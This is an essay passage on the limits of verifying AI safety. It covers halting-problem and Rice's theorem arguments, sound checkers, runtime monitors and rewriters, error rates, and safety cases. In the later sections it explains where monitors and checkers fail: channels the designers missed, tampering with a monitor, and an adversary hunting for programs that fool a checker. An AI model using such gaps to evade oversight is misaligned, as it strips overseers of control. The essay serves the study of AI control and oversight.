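Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss restricted classes of programs as no help with superintelligence. In effect, they predict that a policy of running only programs proved safe would refuse too much important work. They may be right, but measuring how much such a policy refuses would give better evidence than the halting problem does.

To test the prediction, researchers could choose a set of tasks that people want done before they know which ones are easy to verify. They would write a specification for each task and have the same AI attempt it twice, once freely and once with a proof required for every action. They would compare how many tasks the AI completed and how long it took in each case. A separate team would try to get harmful actions past the checker, because a checker that rarely refuses actions is of little use if it can approve unsafe ones.

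The eBPF studies don't provide such a comparison. Sun started from programs that the verifier had refused, as did Zheng and colleagues, while Jia and colleagues started from changes that developers had made to get past it. These studies are good evidence about why wrong refusals happen and how developers respond. Estimating how often they happen would require following a sample of projects from the beginning, including those that developers abandoned because they couldn't get a program accepted.

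## What the theorems still rule out

None of the objections refutes the central result behind the impossibility proofs. No algorithm can always finish and correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. By Rice's theorem, the same is true of any semantic specification that some programs meet and others don't.

The theorems apply no matter who writes the algorithm. A superintelligence might write far better checkers than people can, but they would still be algorithms. If it ran on a computer and did the checking itself, it would be an algorithm too. Alfonseca and colleagues are therefore right that mathematics limits how far we can use one AI to guarantee that another poses no risk of catastrophe, though the limit applies only to methods meant to work for every AI.

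### Five conditions

The result depends on five conditions, and dropping any one of them makes some kind of checker possible.

| Condition | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|
| The checker must handle every program | A checker that is always right about some restricted class of programs |
| Programs can use unlimited memory | A checker that tries every state, given enough time |
| Safety depends on what a program computes | A checker that enforces rules about the code by reading it |
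| The checker never makes a mistake | A sound checker that refuses some safe programs, or a complete one that certifies some unsafe programs |
| The checker always gives an answer | A checker that sometimes says "unknown", or that searches for violations and may never finish |

The memory condition matters to some engineers. *On Undecidability Results of Real Programming Languages*, by Kirner, Zimmermann and Richter, argues that some important languages, particularly those for small computers inside other devices, describe only finite-state systems. The halting problem is decidable for such systems, so it doesn't rule out calculating exactly how long a program might take in the worst case, as people often argue it does. Engineers may still have to settle for a cautious estimate, because the exact calculation might take far too long.

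Dropping either of the last two conditions has much the same effect. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, points out that we can make a tester that sometimes says "I don't know" always say yes or no by replacing "I don't know" with "no". The new tester makes mistakes that the old one didn't, although both have the same information. Similarly, a sound checker that refuses a safe program is mistaken if "refused" means "unsafe", but not if it means "not shown to be safe".

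### A safe program that the checker must refuse

For sound checkers there is a sharper result, and its proof doesn't use the halting problem. Let C be any sound checker, and consider this program, which is built like the one that defeated checkers with a deadline:

```
me = the text of this program
if C certifies me:
    HarmHumans()
otherwise:
    stop
```

A program can obtain its own text without paradox. Melo and colleagues note that on an ordinary computer, it can copy its code from memory. A program without that access can use the same trick as this instruction: Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks." Anyone who obeys it will print the whole instruction.

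We can now show that C must refuse the program even though it is safe:

1. Suppose C certified the program. The program would then do harm, so C would have certified an unsafe program, which a sound checker never does.
2. So C does not certify it, and the program stops without doing anything. (If C never finished, the program would wait forever, which is also harmless.)
3. The program is therefore safe, and C fails to certify it.

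This step also requires the semantic condition. If the specification only banned the text "HarmHumans()", the program would violate it by containing that text, and C would correctly refuse the program.

We can prove that the program is safe, although C can't certify it, because our proof assumes that C is sound. If C certified the program using the same assumption, the assumption would be false.

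A better checker can accept the program. Suppose C₂ certifies this program and otherwise does whatever C does. C₂ is sound because the program is safe. But C₂ must refuse another program, one that runs C₂ on itself and does harm if C₂ certifies it. C refuses that program too, since the two checkers disagree about only one program. A third checker can accept both programs, and so on. Valmari uses the same construction to show that every halting tester fails on infinitely many cases, but that for any given case, some tester answers correctly.

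Combining the whole sequence into one checker doesn't help either. We could write a sound checker that recognises and certifies every self-checking program in the sequence, but it could not certify its own self-checking program.

These refusals do little practical harm. The program above is useless, since it only ever runs C and stops. We could make it useful by replacing "stop" with instructions to sort a list, and C would still have to refuse it. But someone who wanted to sort a list could delete the part that runs C, and C might well certify the rest. To show that a checker refuses programs people need, we have to test it on such programs, as the eBPF studies did.

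Valmari also gives a lower limit on the size of a halting tester. If it gives a definite answer for every program of up to n characters, it must be nearly n characters long or longer. A program P built around the tester shows why. P goes through all programs in order of length, runs each one that the tester classifies as halting, and stops when it reaches one for which the tester gives no definite answer. P must reach such a program eventually, or the tester would solve the halting problem. By then P has run every halting program of up to n characters, so it has taken longer than any of them. P halts but isn't one of them, so it must have more than n characters. Since P is the tester plus a fixed amount of code, the tester must be nearly as long.

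No checker of a fixed size can settle every case as programs get longer. A short checker can still certify many long programs, as the 300-line Metamath checker could if each program came with a proof.

### Recognising harm and ruling it out

Someone watching a program can recognise a forbidden act when the program attempts it, and so can sometimes prevent harm they couldn't have predicted. But if the program never attempts the act, there may be no point at which they can conclude that it never will.

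In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before it breaks one. One of his examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop it when it tries to send a message. Like the guard who blocks every call to HarmHumans(), the monitor doesn't have to know in advance whether the program will ever try to break the rule.

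Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if each run can be judged by itself, every violation shows up after a finite time, and nothing that happens later can make up for a violation. Some important rules don't meet these conditions.

A rule against leaking secrets is one of them. A program that prints "hello" reveals something about the password if a different password would have made it print "goodbye", but reveals nothing if it always prints "hello". A monitor that sees only one run can't tell which kind of program it is watching.

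A monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody may have to wait forever for a printer, for another reason. However long somebody has waited, the printer might become free in the next second. If we set a maximum wait of ten minutes, a violation has a definite time, but the monitor still can't prevent it by stopping the program, because the clock keeps running. Schneider notes that the monitor could enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps.

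In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compared monitors with two other ways to enforce a rule on a program. A static check accepts or rejects the program before it runs. A rewriter changes the program before it runs. The new program must always obey the rule, and if the original already obeyed it, the new program must behave the same way.

A rewriter can deal with HaltHarm by replacing the instruction HarmHumans() with an instruction to stop. If T halts, the new program stops instead of harming anyone. If T runs forever, the new program behaves exactly like the old one. The rewriter therefore meets both requirements for every T and I without determining whether T halts. This is consistent with the undecidability of harm, because nobody can always tell whether the rewriting has changed what the program does. Anyone who could would also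 know whether the original was safe. Hamlen and colleagues prove a general version of this.

The table gives four of their examples. "Yes" means that the method can enforce the rule on every program without blocking programs that obey it.

| Rule | Static check | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never write to the part of the disk that starts the computer | No | Yes | Yes |
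| Behave as if a certain secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| Finish on at least one input | No | No | No |

A monitor can't enforce the rule about the secret file, because that would require comparing what the program does with what it would have done if the file weren't there. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that the file never appears when the program lists a folder's contents. This change prevents programs from reacting to the file and doesn't affect those that would have ignored it.

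The last rule requires something to happen rather than forbidding it. A rewriter could make every program finish on some input by adding an instruction to stop, but this would also change programs that already finished on a different input. To leave those programs alone, it would have to identify them. Rules that require an AI to achieve something good often have this form, and they are harder to enforce from outside than prohibitions. The designers of a particular system may still be able to prove that it meets such a rule.

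Monitors also have to act in time. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor can detect this, but two programs are already using it at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine at that signal whether the program would ever use the resource again, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Somebody who gives an AI agent a password on the understanding that the agent will never use it after today faces much the same problem.

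And a monitor can stop only the acts its designers thought to include. For the rule about messages, Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". The monitor also has to be out of the program's reach, or the program could tamper with it. Designers face the same problems in keeping an agent away from the button.

### What a small error rate would mean

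Alfonseca and colleagues think that at best we could achieve an arbitrarily small error rate. That rate has to be measured over some set, and if the set is all programs, the rate depends heavily on how we write programs down and count them.

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) gives an algorithm that correctly determines whether a Turing machine halts for a share of machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows. The result is for machines whose tape has a left-hand end, where the machine starts at that end and crashes if it moves off it.

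The algorithm works because nearly all of these machines crash. If we choose a machine's instructions at random, there is a 50% chance that it moves left on its first step and immediately falls off the end of the tape. If it moves right instead, and has a great many states, it will probably keep entering states it hasn't been in before, so each move is equally likely to be left or right. A machine that keeps moving at random like this will eventually fall off, with probability 1. The algorithm therefore only has to run an n-state machine for n steps, by which time it has almost certainly crashed.

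We learn very little from this about programs anyone would want to run. The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because there is no edge to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov admit that this is unsatisfactory. For machines with such a tape, they could show only that about 13.5% are easy, because those machines contain no instruction to halt.

*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set "almost decidable" if we can confine the undecidable part to a negligible share of cases. But Hamkins and Miasnikov warn that we can make any set of cases negligible by numbering them differently, with large gaps between the hard ones. Valmari makes the same point with an imaginary language, SpaciousC++, which is the same as C++ except that a program stops immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. People could write any C++ program in SpaciousC++ by adding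 enough spaces. Yet almost every SpaciousC++ program stops immediately, so a tester that recognises only those programs has a failure rate close to zero.

Alfonseca and colleagues cite *On approximating real-world Halting Problems*, a 2005 paper by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler, in support of approximate solutions, but its results are less encouraging than the citation suggests. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler say that whether good approximations exist "highly depends on the underlying encodings". As Valmari recounts, they studied languages in which every program has so many equivalent copies that the copies always make up at least some fixed share of all long programs. For such a language, there is an error rate above zero that every tester that always answers yes or no exceeds at infinitely many program lengths. They also showed that for any target error rate, however small, some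 tester meets it at infinitely many lengths. So an arbitrarily small error rate may be achievable at some lengths and not at others.

The copies matter because a program that defeats a checker has copies that defeat it too. If we add a comment to the self-checking program above, the new program will run C on its own text, comment included, so C must refuse it as well. It is hard to establish whether real languages have enough copies for these proofs. Valmari tried to settle the question for C++ and couldn't.

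Even when the share of hard programs can't shrink to zero, it may be tiny. Suppose a language has 100 characters and lets any text follow a program's last instruction, and the program can read that text. If the self-checking program is 1,000 characters long, then one in 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of any greater length begins with it, and C must refuse all of them. That share stays the same as texts get longer, but nobody would come across such a text by chance. Other programs may also be hard for C, but this argument doesn't show how many.

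A slight change to the question can also reverse the answer. Valmari considers languages in which a program can't read extra text added to its end. If the question is whether programs halt without input, then for any positive failure rate, some tester stays below it at every program length. Most long programs are short programs with extra text, so the tester can look up the answers for the short ones in a table, though possibly nobody knows what the table should contain. If the question is whether each program halts when given its own text, there is a positive failure rate that every tester reaches at infinitely many lengths.

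None of these figures is the chance that a checker will be wrong about an AI somebody has built, because companies don't make AIs by typing characters at random, and an attacker will look for the rare programs that fool the checker. A useful error rate would have to come from the systems people actually submit, including hostile ones.

### Asking for evidence about one system

The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that certain promises can't be kept. If a company claims its product can tell whether any AI is safe, a buyer should ask which of the five conditions the company has dropped. The product may work only on certain kinds of system, check only the code's form, make mistakes or sometimes give no answer. If the company replies that all real computers are finite, the buyer should ask how long the check takes.

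The same goes for laws. A law that approved every AI passing one standard test would assume that the test never passes a system it should fail. Such a test can be sound if it rejects enough systems, but lawmakers must then decide what to do about useful systems that fail.

The alternative is to ask for evidence about the system in question. As CSER put it, we routinely "predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code". Engineers in industries such as rail and nuclear power set out this kind of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a given use and environment. A regulator can require a safety case from every developer without having a single test that works for every system.

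Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to summarise patients' records, and has to show that it won't send them to outsiders. The safety case might include:

- a proof that a monitor blocks every message the agent tries to send after it has read a record;
- an inspection of the computer, and attempts by hired attackers to get data out, to check that the monitor covers every way of sending a message;
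- evidence that the agent can't alter the monitor.

The proof about the monitor would hold however the agent behaved. The evidence from the attackers would be weaker, since they might have missed something. None of this would show that the summaries were accurate. The hospital would have to establish that separately, perhaps by having doctors compare a sample with the original records. If the hospital later connected the agent to a printer, the proof about the monitor would still be valid, but somebody would have to check whether a printed page counted as a message.
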